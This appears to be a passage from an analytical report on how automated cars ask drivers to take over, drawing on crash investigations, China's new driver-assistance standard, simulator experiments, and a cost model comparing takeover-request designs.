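Crashes like this one are often compared with a June 2022 NHTSA finding about Tesla's Autopilot, also a Level 2 system. NHTSA had examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, most of which were stationary at the scene of an earlier incident. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), Autopilot gave up control, on average, under a second before the car first hit something.

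The figure is an average, so some of the sixteen drivers may have had longer. Futurism, a technology site, reported the figure as though it applied to every crash, and argued that it cast doubt on crash reports that seemed to clear Autopilot. That argument is sound regardless of the exact timing. If a system switches off just before impact, a record of what was driving at the moment of collision will not show it. The same would be true at Tongling, where NOA disengaged when the driver took over and the car was under manual control when it hit the barrier.

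The Tesla drivers had more warning than the figure suggests, because a separate collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, though only just before impact. Where video existed, it showed that drivers could have seen the danger an average of eight seconds before impact. Yet in the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars recorded that all of them had their hands on the wheel. Detecting hands on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that a driver is watching the road, which also limits what Xiaomi's hands-off alert could have achieved.

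NHTSA later studied a larger set of Autopilot crashes. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 frontal crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, between two and five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. A timely warning might have alerted many of the inattentive drivers in the 59 crashes with the most time. In the eight with the least, even an attentive driver might only have been able to soften the impact.

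### Responsibility and protection

Carmakers can argue that a Level 2 warning is not a handover, because the driver is already responsible for watching the road and needs no time to take over that duty. On this view, the obstacle warning gave the driver an extra chance to avoid the crash, but she should not have depended on it. The SU7's manual similarly states that drivers must stay in control at all times and are responsible for accidents. Carmakers can also argue that drivers who receive reliable early warnings may stop looking for hazards themselves.

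The Tesla data partly support this argument, because an attentive driver could have avoided many of those crashes without any warning. But assigning responsibility doesn't make the warning more useful. A driver who is watching will often have seen the barrier already, and a driver who isn't may need most of the remaining time to understand the alert. Two seconds' notice therefore helps only a small group of drivers. The mother of the driver at Tongling asked who could react within two seconds, and her daughter did react in that time but still hit the barrier.

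NHTSA says in its 2022 document that a driver's misuse of a system, such as inattention, does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the maker could have foreseen the misuse from the system's design. Tesla partly conceded this in December 2023, when it recalled every model with any version of Autopilot. The company concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls might not be enough for a system that needs constant supervision.

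Industry sources quoted in Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) said that the driver remained responsible at Level 2, but that Chinese rules did not settle how to divide responsibility when a system asked for a takeover and the driver did not respond in time.

### The Chinese rules that followed

On 17 September 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft safety standard for driver assistance. Its tests included a motorway roadworks scenario like the one at Tongling, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. A later draft, described in Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), kept the driver primarily responsible while the system is on.

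The ministry announced the approved standard on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LI, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). The standard, GB 47955-2026, is mandatory and applies to systems that work in a single lane, systems that can change lanes, and systems like NOA that follow a navigation route. It does not cover Level 3 cars, which need separate permits. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have combined driver assistance and more than 30% have a navigation-based system.

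The standard also sets requirements for data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*. Better records could settle questions such as whether the driver at Tongling had two seconds or four, if investigators can get them without relying on the carmaker. Experts quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily had called for carmakers to upload takeover times and AEB activations to a third party.

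EVMagz reports that a separate rule makes automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory on new light vehicles from 2028. The SU7 already had AEB, so the rule will help in a crash like this one only if the system also brakes for barriers.

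## Simulator experiments with longer notice and preliminary warnings

The driver at Tongling acted about a second after the warning and still hit the barrier. To study how much notice drivers need, researchers can give dozens of them the same hazard, vary the notice, and count how many cope. Doing this on a public road would be dangerous, so most of the research uses driving simulators. Participants sit at the controls in front of large screens, and a computer drives until it asks them to take over.

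### How long drivers take

For their review, Liang and colleagues searched two databases for research on takeovers from 2010 to 2025. They found 277 records, removed 74 duplicates and 103 off-topic papers, and kept the remaining 100. They mainly compared the findings in words and did not repeat the statistical pooling that earlier reviews had done.

One of those earlier reviews, by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, covers 520 cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the average of those means was 2.72 seconds. Traffic explains some of the variation. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

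Average response times also don't show that most drivers respond fairly quickly while a minority take much longer. In a 2015 experiment by Melcher and colleagues, drivers given ten seconds' notice took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds to respond, with a median of 3.5. A system that allowed only the median time would give the slowest driver about half the time needed just to begin responding.

Drivers can also begin to steer before they are in control. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that a driver may need about ten seconds to respond and another 25 to 30 to regain stable control. The cost model's h, the chance that a driver who takes over will crash, covers that whole period.

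### How much notice is enough, and how much is too much

Researchers have tested notice of 2 to 60 seconds, most often 7. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended notice ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, it gives drivers 6 more seconds after their first deliberate input, more than twice as long as they take to make that input.

That six-second buffer is less well supported than it seems. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the researchers recommended the longest notice they had tried or an even longer one. Their results are good evidence that four or five seconds is too little, but they can't show where extra notice stops helping.

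There is less evidence that notice can be too long. The review proposes that outcomes improve and then worsen as notice increases, but nobody has measured this across the full range, and the review describes the experiments needed to do so. In a 2018 study, Wan and Wu tested notice of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable. But older drivers in a 2020 study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

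Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good outcome. The proposed curve falls at very long notice mainly because of inconvenience and discomfort, while safety stays high. In the cost model, inconvenience and discomfort would raise r, the cost of a request, and leave h much the same. Unnecessary requests are a larger drawback of asking early, but an experiment can't measure their effect if every request precedes a real hazard.

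### Why drivers respond later when they have more time

A driver's takeover time can vary, so an extra second of notice isn't necessarily an extra second for dealing with the hazard. The next table uses the review's figures for experiments by Gold (2013), Dogan (2021), Shahini (2023) and Wu (2024), each with colleagues. The last column is the notice minus the mean takeover time.

| Experiment | Speed (km/h) | Notice (s) | Mean takeover time (s) | Time left (s) |
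|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 2.90, 4.11 |
| Dogan | 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 1.72, 5.20 |
| Shahini | 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 2.95, 5.55, 7.40 |
| Wu | 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.93, 4.02, 7.53, 11.92 |

In Gold's experiment, drivers given two more seconds of notice took over 0.8 seconds later, so they had only 1.2 more seconds after taking over. But two other experiments in the review found that longer notice barely changed takeover time or slightly reduced it, and in Wu's experiment takeover time stopped rising once notice reached 11 seconds.

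Zhang and colleagues found that drivers given longer notice generally took over more slowly but drove better, so a fast takeover can be a sign of worse driving. Much of the delay is useful because it lets the driver check the mirrors, work out what is wrong and choose between braking and changing lanes. A driver with very little time brakes or swerves at once, sometimes too hard.

Some of the delay comes from drivers who could respond sooner but wait. *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with eight seconds' notice at 70 to 80 km/h. The situations were simple, and drivers put off responding because they had plenty of time. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may also wait to find out what the request was for.

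This complicates the review's main proposal, that the car should predict how long a driver will need and add a buffer. Suppose a designer wants a six-second buffer and predicts that drivers will need 2.1 seconds, as Gold's did with five seconds' notice. The car would then ask 8.1 seconds ahead. But if the trend between five and seven seconds' notice continued, drivers given 8.1 seconds would take 3.3 seconds to respond, leaving a buffer of only 4.8. To leave the full six, the car would have to ask about ten seconds ahead. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, but the prediction still has to account for how much notice the car will give.

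### An experiment with four to seven seconds

Tanshi and Söffker varied the notice in a simulator with a fixed seat and five screens. They report 83 participants, aged 20 to 35, although their counts of men and women add up to 87. Each participant met three situations, in varying order, while reading or proofreading text on a mounted screen:

- a stationary car blocking the lane at 130 km/h, with another vehicle coming up behind in the next lane
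- a motorway exit at 50 km/h
- a right turn at a country crossroads at 80 km/h, with a pedestrian and a cyclist in the side road

One group always had seven seconds' notice. Two other groups had five or six seconds in their first drive and four in the later ones. One of these two groups also saw a picture showing where the danger was on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road.

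No driver with seven seconds' notice crashed. The group with shorter notice and no picture had seven crashes, and the group with the picture had two. All but one of these crashes involved the stationary car. At the crossroads, more than 60% of the drivers with shorter notice failed to make the turn, compared with under 5% of those with seven seconds.

The picture made drivers slower to take over. At the stationary car, they took 3.64 seconds on average with it and 2.89 seconds without it, but fewer of them crashed with the picture. Comparing the two displays by takeover time alone would therefore have favored the one with more crashes.

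Practice seems to have mattered even more than notice. Seven of the nine crashes happened in a participant's first drive, with five or six seconds' notice, and only two in the later drives, with four seconds' notice. The numbers are small, since only about nine people in each group would have met the stationary car first. But if a real car seldom asks its driver to take over, most of its requests will go to drivers as unpractised as these were in their first drive.

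### A formula for the notice

From these results, Tanshi and Söffker derive a formula for how much notice, in seconds, a car should give:

notice = s + e + 1.9a + 0.2j + v + d − k

The terms are:

- s, the time to perceive the request, at most 0.3
- e, between 1 and 2, depending on how much the person drives
- a, the number of other road users the driver has to take in
- j, the number of junctions
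- v, between 0.25 and 1, depending on the car's speed relative to the hazard
- d, which is 2.7 if the driver is holding a device and otherwise zero
- k, which is 0.4 if the driver has recently had a takeover and otherwise zero

The researchers got the figure of 1.9 seconds per vehicle by assuming that the slowest, least experienced driver approaching the stationary car needed exactly seven seconds. With two vehicles to watch, this gives 0.3 + 2 + 2x + 1 = 7, so x is 1.85, which they rounded up. They made the same assumption for the crossroads, where the known terms add up to 6.5 seconds, and divided the remaining half-second among three junctions, at roughly 0.2 seconds each.

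With two vehicles at 130 km/h, a fairly experienced driver (s = 0.2, e = 1.5) needs 6.5 seconds, or about 235 metres of road. If the sensors can't see that far, the car can determine in advance that a request alone won't be enough. The researchers suggest it should then help with steering and stability, and it could also slow down sooner.

The formula has never been tested on new situations. It returns about seven seconds for the two situations it came from because the researchers solved it to give that result. Elsewhere it can give implausible answers. The same driver approaching an empty junction at 50 km/h, after a recent takeover, would get 1.75 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time of any group in the experiment. The value of k is particularly doubtful. The researchers calculated it by multiplying seven seconds by 0.053, a statistic for how much of the variation in takeover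 times is associated with the order of the drives. The product has no clear meaning because the statistic describes a share of the variation, not of the time itself.

The most credible claim is that drivers should get more notice in heavier traffic, which fits the slower responses Körber's group measured on busy roads. A fixed notice of seven seconds is therefore most likely to be too short in dense traffic, where mistakes also involve more people.

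### Warning the driver first

Sensors often can't provide ten seconds' notice. A preliminary warning may avoid this problem, because the system can give it before detecting any hazard. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea at zebra crossings. Crossings are marked on the map, so the car can warn of one without detecting a pedestrian.

The experiment had 41 participants, aged 20 to 57 and mostly men. The analysis covered the driving of 38, excluding two who became ill in the simulator and one who had trouble understanding the system. The car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h while participants played *Angry Birds* or *Candy Crush* on a tablet. Each session lasted about 14 minutes and included five zebra crossings. At two of them, pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a lorry.

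In one session, the car gave a preliminary warning 12 seconds before every crossing. A gong sounded, a voice said "Please monitor" and a yellow eye lit up on the dashboard. If pedestrians appeared, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, which left five seconds before a collision. In another session, the car gave only the takeover request, also with five seconds' notice. Every participant did both, and the researchers varied which came first.

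| Measure | Warning, then request | Request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the request came | 61 of 68 events | 15 of 67 events |
| First hand on the wheel, relative to the request | 0.38 s before | 2.64 s after |
| Start of braking after the request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Usefulness, out of 100 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
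| Satisfaction, out of 100 | 88.5 | 80.6 |

Drivers braked 0.44 seconds earlier after a warning, which at a braking rate of 8 m/s² takes nearly 13 km/h off the speed of an impact. The warnings caused almost no unnecessary takeovers, as only one driver braked in 114 approaches to an empty crossing. Participants trusted the system more with the warnings, and 31 of the 38 preferred it that way. They looked at the road about equally often between crossings in both sessions, so the warnings did not stop them from playing.

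Later work had similar results, though it measured opinions more than driving. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) describes an online simulation with 60 people, in which some scenarios included a preparatory alert before the takeover request. Participants rated those scenarios higher for notice and preparedness, and better understood the reason for the request. The alert made it only modestly easier to switch away from a distracting task.

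### Whether warnings resolve the dilemma

The zebra-crossing experiment shows that a warning makes drivers readier, but it leaves two gaps in the case for warnings.

It compared a warning followed by a late request with a late request alone, but did not include a car that simply asked the driver to take over 12 seconds ahead. It also could not measure how many crashes the warnings prevented, because the only collision in either session happened when a participant deliberately didn't brake, to see whether the car would.

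The other gap is that pedestrians appeared at two in every five crossings. With the illustrative costs used earlier, a 40% chance of failure is far too high for a warning alone, and the car should ask the driver to take over at once. If a warning halves the cost of a late request, as in the earlier example, and itself costs a fifth as much as a request, it is the best choice only when p, the chance that the system fails, is between about 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 86. At least 98% of such warnings would be unnecessary.

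Nobody knows whether drivers would still look up after dozens of warnings that were not followed by a takeover request. False alarms can make people less responsive, and Lu and colleagues caution that drivers might begin to ignore the warnings after longer use on real roads. Even in their short experiment, drivers had looked back at the game by the time the request came in seven of the 68 events. Warning drivers more than 12 seconds ahead would give them more time to prepare, but also more time for their attention to drift.

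Frequent warnings also remove the benefit of a Level 3 car. In the experiment, the warnings took up at most one minute of the 14. But if a town had a crossing every 300 metres, a car at 50 km/h would reach one every 22 seconds, and the 12-second warnings would keep the driver watching the road for more than half of the journey. The driver would have under ten seconds between warnings to return to a film or an email, so the car might as well ask them to watch the road throughout the town.

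Preliminary warnings are therefore useful when the car is likely to be unsure only in a few places known in advance, such as mapped roadworks on a long motorway. They are much less useful if the car is often unsure, or if it becomes unsure only when its sensors detect something strange.

The car can instead display its uncertainty without demanding the driver's attention. Lu and colleagues describe a 2013 simulator study by Beller and colleagues in which a symbol appeared when the situation was unclear, for example when the car in front drove between two lanes. The system made no takeover request, so participants decided for themselves whether to step in. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol intervened with more time to spare. Other researchers tried lights that continuously showed how well the system was working. A light interrupts less than a gong, but a driver absorbed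 in something else may not look at it.

### When the request never comes

All of these designs depend on the system detecting its own difficulty, which no car, including the one in Tempe, has always done. Lu and colleagues added a third session to find out what drivers do when the system fails to detect it. The car gave its warning at three crossings. The first two were empty, but at the third, pedestrians stepped out and the car did not ask the driver to take over.

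Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three were looking at the road with their hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had been expecting a request. The other 35 braked later than they had after their second request (2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared, compared with 1.82) and came closer to a collision. The researchers had told all the drivers that a request would come only if the system detected the danger. The drivers had apparently learned to respond to the sound rather than to the pedestrians.

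A good warning system can thus make the failures it misses more dangerous. After each reliable request, drivers respond better to the next one, but they also have more reason to wait for a request before taking over.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied failures that came without any warning. They put 48 experienced drivers, aged 23 to 42, in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car. During one drive through a town, the system failed six times, for instance when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

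The researchers compared four head-up displays. One group of drivers saw no extra information, another saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path, and a fourth saw both. When the system failed, a box would be missing or the path would run through the hazard, so a driver could notice a mistake that the system had missed.

In 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%, the driver never took over. Drivers who did take over often did so very late, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. These results may overstate how well the drivers did, because the simulator paused as soon as someone braked or steered, and the researchers counted any such takeover as a success. Some of these drivers would probably still have crashed. At night, or when the hazard was hidden at first, drivers took over less often and later.

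The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but the researchers found an indirect effect. Drivers with the displays reported greater awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported greater awareness took over more often. However, each of the eight combinations of display and lighting had only six drivers. Participants also rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had turned out, so it is uncertain whether greater awareness led them to take over or taking over led them to report greater awareness.

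The boxes raised awareness most, while displays with the planned path mainly raised trust. Raising trust is bad for safety during a failure, when the driver needs to doubt the car. Drivers were less aware with both than with the boxes alone, perhaps because there was too much to look at.

### Drivers who don't know why they were asked

A driver who is told only "Take over!" has to guess the reason. If the car asks for help because of a sharp bend, but there is also thin fog, the driver may blame the fog and then trust the car on the next sharp bend in clear weather. Matsuo and colleagues tested whether explanations prevent this mistake in 45 drivers aged 22 to 28 who had never used automated driving.

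The simulated Level 3 car could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or fog with visibility under 40 metres. All participants read about these limits in a manual beforehand. They then completed 13 drives at 80 km/h with different mixtures of bends and fog. In eight of the drives, the car asked them to take over, each time with ten seconds' notice. The UN rule for Level 3 cars normally gives drivers the same amount of time to respond.

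The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 15. One heard only "Take over!" Another also heard the cause, such as "Sharp curve". The third heard the cause and, after switching the automation back on, a ten-second explanation that included the exact limit. On the 14th drive, the automation switched off at a sharp bend in clear weather without asking the driver to take over. A driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about a second and a half later.

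| Group | Median score on the car's limits (out of 13) | Took over before the switch-off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Cause | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Cause and later explanation | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Naming the cause improved drivers' knowledge but barely changed the number of crashes. The explanation seems to have reduced crashes, although no group heard it without the cause, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The explanation did not increase drivers' reported workload, probably partly because the car gave it only after the emergency, when the driver could listen.

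The conditions favoured the explanation. The car had two limits, each a single number, and road signs gave the radius of every bend, so participants could compare each sign with a limit they had recently heard several times. A learned driving system often has no such limit. If it becomes unsure because a scene is unlike its training data, it may not be able to give a reason that helps the driver anticipate the next failure.

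Even so, the results for the group without explanations should concern designers. Nearly half of these drivers crashed when the ninth request did not come, although they had read the manual, had no game or film to distract them, and had experienced eight correct requests within about two hours.

### From the simulator to the road

Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers on real roads, reported by four manufacturers. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half of the 2.72 seconds in the pooled research. The two figures mostly describe different drivers, so they don't show that simulators make people slow. The manufacturers' reports come from test cars, whose drivers are paid to watch the road, while many simulator participants are reading or playing a game.

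Several features of simulator studies probably make drivers look more capable than they would be on the road. Participants know that something will happen, and it happens every few minutes. In the experiments by Lu, Tanshi, Wang and Matsuo, participants' average ages were between 23 and 30, and some studies have found that older people respond more slowly. Few participants are tired. Lu's drivers met only pedestrians at zebra crossings, so they soon knew what to look for.

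Other features may make drivers look worse. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, which may encourage people to wait and see. Drivers can't feel braking in a simulator that doesn't move, so they may brake differently and be less aware of whether the car is still driving itself.

Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to real roads than absolute times, because these distortions affect both conditions. A warning will probably bring a real driver's eyes to the road sooner, but the gain may not be 0.44 seconds. The simulator is also unlikely to be the only cause of the failures to act. Lu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues in which drivers of real cars sometimes failed to prevent a collision, even though the car had alerted them and they were looking ahead.

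Habits that form over months are much harder to study in a simulator. Sessions in the studies by Lu, Tanshi and Matsuo lasted two hours at most and gave participants at least three chances to take over. The owner of an automated car might drive for weeks between takeover requests and hear hundreds of needless warnings in between.

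## When the driver does not answer: a comparison of request designs

Some drivers will not answer a takeover request, however early it comes. They may be asleep, miss the sound, or hear it and not know what to do. Designers therefore have to decide what the car does if nobody takes over in time.

In the 2016 edition of its driving automation levels, SAE International assumed that a Level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time after issuing a request to intervene". If the driver is still hesitating then, nobody is driving. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) compares this design with three others and concludes that Level 3, as SAE then defined it, was not worth building.

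### Four ways to ask

Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba and Thomas Sheridan of MIT generated designs for the takeover request using a ten-step scale of how much a machine decides for itself. Sheridan helped devise the scale in 1978, and it is separate from SAE's levels of driving automation.

*RTI のデザイン候補を系統的に生成してみよう* (Inagaki, 2018) rules out most of the steps for a takeover request. Steps 1 to 4 let the person choose another action or ignore the advice, but the car needs the driver to do one particular thing. From step 7 upwards, the machine acts first and informs the person afterwards, so the driver would learn of the handover when the car was already out of control. That leaves steps 5 and 6, and step 6.5, which Inagaki and two colleagues added in 1998.

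| Design | What the car asks | If the driver is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Timed release (baseline) | Take over within T seconds | The car lets go after T seconds |
| Confirmed takeover (step 5) | Take over; the car lets go once you are driving | The car brings itself to a safe state, such as a stop |
| Refusal allowed (step 6) | Take over within T seconds, or refuse | The car lets go after T seconds; it stops itself only if the driver refuses |
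| Immediate release (step 6.5) | Take over at once; the car is about to let go | The car lets go almost immediately |

Step 6 works better in aviation than in the car. Inagaki and Sheridan describe an airliner that starts a countdown when the cabin loses pressure, then descends by itself unless the crew intervenes, so the safe action happens even if the crew does not respond. When a driver does not respond, the car gives up control by default, which leaves nobody driving.

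### The expected utilities

Let a be the benefit of a successful takeover, b the benefit of the car's own fallback, and c the cost of a car that nobody controls. As before, q is the chance that the driver takes over in time. With refusal allowed, v is the chance that the driver refuses. Immediate release leaves so little time that both the chance and the quality of a takeover fall, to q′ and a′. The expected utilities are then:

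- Timed release: qa − (1 − q)c
- Confirmed takeover: qa + (1 − q)b
- Refusal allowed: qa + vb − (1 − q − v)c
- Immediate release: q′a′ − (1 − q′)c

The term qa cancels when the first three lines are compared, because it appears in each. Confirmed takeover beats refusal allowed by (1 − q − v)(b + c), which is the share of drivers who stay silent multiplied by the difference in value between a car that stops itself and a car that nobody controls. Refusal allowed beats timed release by v(b + c). Timed release beats immediate release because more drivers take over and they do it better. The ranking from best to worst is therefore confirmed takeover, refusal allowed, timed release, immediate release.

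The ranking does not require measuring a, b or c, as long as the car's own fallback is better than no control at all (b + c > 0). It does assume that q is the same in the first three designs, which Inagaki and Sheridan justify by noting that the driver gets the same information and the same time in each.

That assumption could fail. A driver who knows that the car will stop by itself has less reason to hurry, so confirmed takeover might lower q. Some drivers who would otherwise have taken over might also press a refusal button if they had one. Whether these effects could overturn the ranking depends on how large the costs are.

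### The example with ten seconds' notice

The illustrative figures from the earlier example can be put into this model. A request costs 1, a crash costs 10,000, and with ten seconds' notice 90% of drivers take over, of whom 0.2% crash. A takeover therefore costs 20 on average. In that example, the car kept driving if nobody answered. Suppose instead that it stops, at an average cost of 50 in delay and risk to other traffic. Asking then costs

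1 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 24.

The chance p that the system would have failed has dropped out, because automated driving ends whether or not the driver responds. If the car lets go and a crash is certain, asking costs

1 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,019.

If the car never asks, the expected loss is 10,000p, so each design has its own value of p above which asking is better than not asking. In the next table, half of the drivers who would otherwise not have answered are assumed to refuse when the design allows it. For immediate release, the table uses the earlier figures for three seconds' notice, when half of drivers respond and 5% of those crash. All the numbers are illustrative.

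| Design | Cost of asking | Asking beats never asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed takeover | 24 | 0.0024 |
| Refusal allowed | 521.5 | 0.052 |
| Timed release | 1,019 | 0.10 |
| Immediate release | 5,251 | 0.53 |

The car's response to a silent driver therefore affects the decision to ask more than almost anything else in the model. At p = 0.01, a car with confirmed takeover should ask, but a car with timed release should not, because asking would be ten times as bad as driving on with a 1% chance of a crash. A manufacturer that chose timed release would have good reason to suppress the early, doubtful requests that give drivers the most time.

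Even if q fell to zero, so that nobody ever answered, a request with confirmed takeover would still rank ahead of timed release. Its loss would be 51, a twentieth of the loss from timed release. Tempting drivers to refuse is also a small problem, because each driver who refuses instead of taking over adds 30 to the loss, while each who refuses instead of staying silent reduces it by 9,950.

However, the ranking covers only cars that ask. A car that can stop by itself at a loss of 50 could also do so without asking. Asking first is better here because a takeover carries a loss of only 20. If 0.6% of drivers who took over crashed instead of 0.2%, that loss would be 60, and the car should stop without asking.

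A dependable stop can also justify asking later. Suppose the car waits until three seconds remain, when it is clear whether it will fail, and that a last-moment emergency stop has an average loss of 1,000 because it sometimes ends in a collision. Waiting then has an expected loss of 751p, compared with 5,251p when an unanswered request led to a crash. Asking with ten seconds remaining is better only if p is above about 0.032, so the car can leave the driver alone in many more cases.

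### The value of a veto

Inagaki and Sheridan call the gain from letting drivers refuse, v(b + c), the value of veto power. Drivers who doubt that they can cope can use a refusal button to make the car stop. With timed release, they have no way to tell the car, and if they hesitate, nobody is in control once the car lets go. In the example, if 5% of all drivers refuse, the veto is worth 0.05 × 9,950, or about 498.

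A driver who is asleep or has fainted cannot press a button. The button helps drivers who are awake and realize within a few seconds that they are not ready. Matsuo and colleagues gave some drivers no reason for the request, which would make it hard for them to judge whether to refuse.

In confirmed takeover, silence and refusal both end in a stop, so a veto adds nothing in the model. On a real road, a refusal would let the car start braking sooner. At 100 km/h, ten seconds' notice is about 278 metres. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² takes about 129 metres, so to stop before the hazard, the car has to start braking within 5.4 seconds of the request, and the driver has only that long to respond. In the experiment by Melcher and colleagues, which also gave ten seconds' notice, the slowest driver took 6.7 seconds. If the driver refuses after two seconds, the car has 222 metres left, enough to stop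 at a gentle 1.7 m/s².

### Slowing down while asking

The car can also start slowing when it makes the request. Inagaki and Sheridan expect the driver to feel that something has changed, have more time before the hazard, and be more likely to take over because they are less panicked. A crash at a lower speed would also do less harm.

If the car slows at only 1 m/s² from the moment it asks, it can wait 9.8 seconds before it has to brake at 3 m/s², instead of 5.4 seconds. The driver then has nearly all of the ten seconds' notice to respond.

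If the only effect of slowing is to raise q by s, the utility of timed release rises by s(a + c), because some drivers who would have left the car uncontrolled now drive it. The design that allows refusal gains similarly, and gains more if calmer drivers also refuse more often. Immediate release gains nothing because the car gives up control before slowing can help.

For confirmed takeover, the gain is s(a − b), which is negative if the car's own fallback is safer than a takeover. In that case, persuading more drivers to take over makes the outcome worse. In the example, where a stop counts as a loss of 50, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the expected loss when the car asks from 24 to 22.5. If a stop counted as a loss of 10, the same increase would raise the expected loss from 20 to 20.5.

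This result leaves out the lower speed and better driving that slowing might bring, so it is less troubling than it looks. Inagaki and Sheridan accept that including them would strengthen the case for slowing. They assumed, but did not test, that slowing makes drivers more likely to respond. Their ranking of the four designs is the same with or without this assumption.

### Whether a car that doubts itself can stop

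Confirmed takeover depends on the car being able to bring itself to a safe state just after it has reported a problem. How likely that is depends on the problem. A car approaching the end of its mapped motorway still has working sensors and brakes, and can stop about as well as it could a minute earlier. A car with a blinded camera may be able to slow down in its lane but not check that the shoulder is clear. If the brakes may be faulty, the car can't rely on being able to stop.

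Suppose the stop fails in a fifth of cases and each failure ends in a crash. The average loss from the fallback rises from 50 to 2,040, and the average loss from asking rises from 24 to 223. The car should then ask only if p is above about 0.022, nine times the earlier threshold. As the fallback gets less reliable, the advantage of confirmed takeover over timed release shrinks, and the two are equal when the car has no more control than it would after releasing control. The ranking stays the same, but the advantage may be smallest in the emergencies where an unresponsive driver most needs it.

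A stop that works as designed can still cause a crash behind the car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which deals with remotely driven cars that lose their connection, cites earlier work by several of the same researchers. They found that a rear-end collision is very likely when a human driver is following, even if the car brakes no harder than a person would. They also reject falling back on a Level 2 function, because it needs a supervisor who is no longer there, and recommend building in a dedicated system beforehand. This remedy also makes sense for doubts about sensing, provided that the system doesn't depend on the sensor or software that caused the doubt.

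If the risk from behind raised the loss from a stop to 500, asking the driver and then stopping if there was no answer would have an expected loss of 69 at p = 0.01. Driving on after no answer, as in the original example, would reduce that to 29. Stopping would become the better response to silence only above p = 0.05. None of the four designs includes driving on, perhaps because Inagaki and Sheridan had in mind a system that has detected that it is about to reach its limits. A car that has detected only a possible problem could also drive on, and could do so at a lower speed.

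### Who should detect the failure

The 2018 analysis starts after the car has decided to ask. Sheridan and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman had addressed an earlier stage of the problem in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), which gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion uses the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the harms of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of failure.

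In terms of costs alone, a detector that misses a share m of failures and raises false alarms in a share f of normal cases costs

pmM + (1 − p)fF,

where M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The better detector is the one with the lower total.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a miss counts as 10,000 units of harm and a false alarm as 20. A watching driver misses 15% of failures and intervenes needlessly in 1% of normal cases, while the car's monitor misses 5% of failures and raises false alarms in 30% of normal cases. At p = 0.01, the monitor is better, with an expected harm of 10.9 against the driver's 15.2. At p = 0.001, the driver is better, with 1.7 against the monitor's 6.5. When failures are this rare, nearly all of the monitor's alarms are false, and the harm they add exceeds the harm it prevents by missing fewer failures.

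The 2018 model omits p and assumes that no request is a false alarm, so a designer can use it to rank the request designs but not to decide how often to use them. The 2000 criterion includes false alarms, but it treats the person and the machine as alternatives for one job. In a Level 3 car they work in sequence, with the system detecting the problem and the driver responding, so either a missed failure or an unanswered request can cause a crash.

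### What SAE changed

Inagaki and Sheridan also argued that confirmed takeover did not fit any of SAE's levels. It went beyond Level 3 because the 2016 definition did not provide for returning control to the system when a driver failed to respond (Inagaki, 2018, *SAE J3016 の自動運転レベル定義には不備がある*). It was not Level 4 either, because a Level 4 system must manage without expecting the driver to respond at all.

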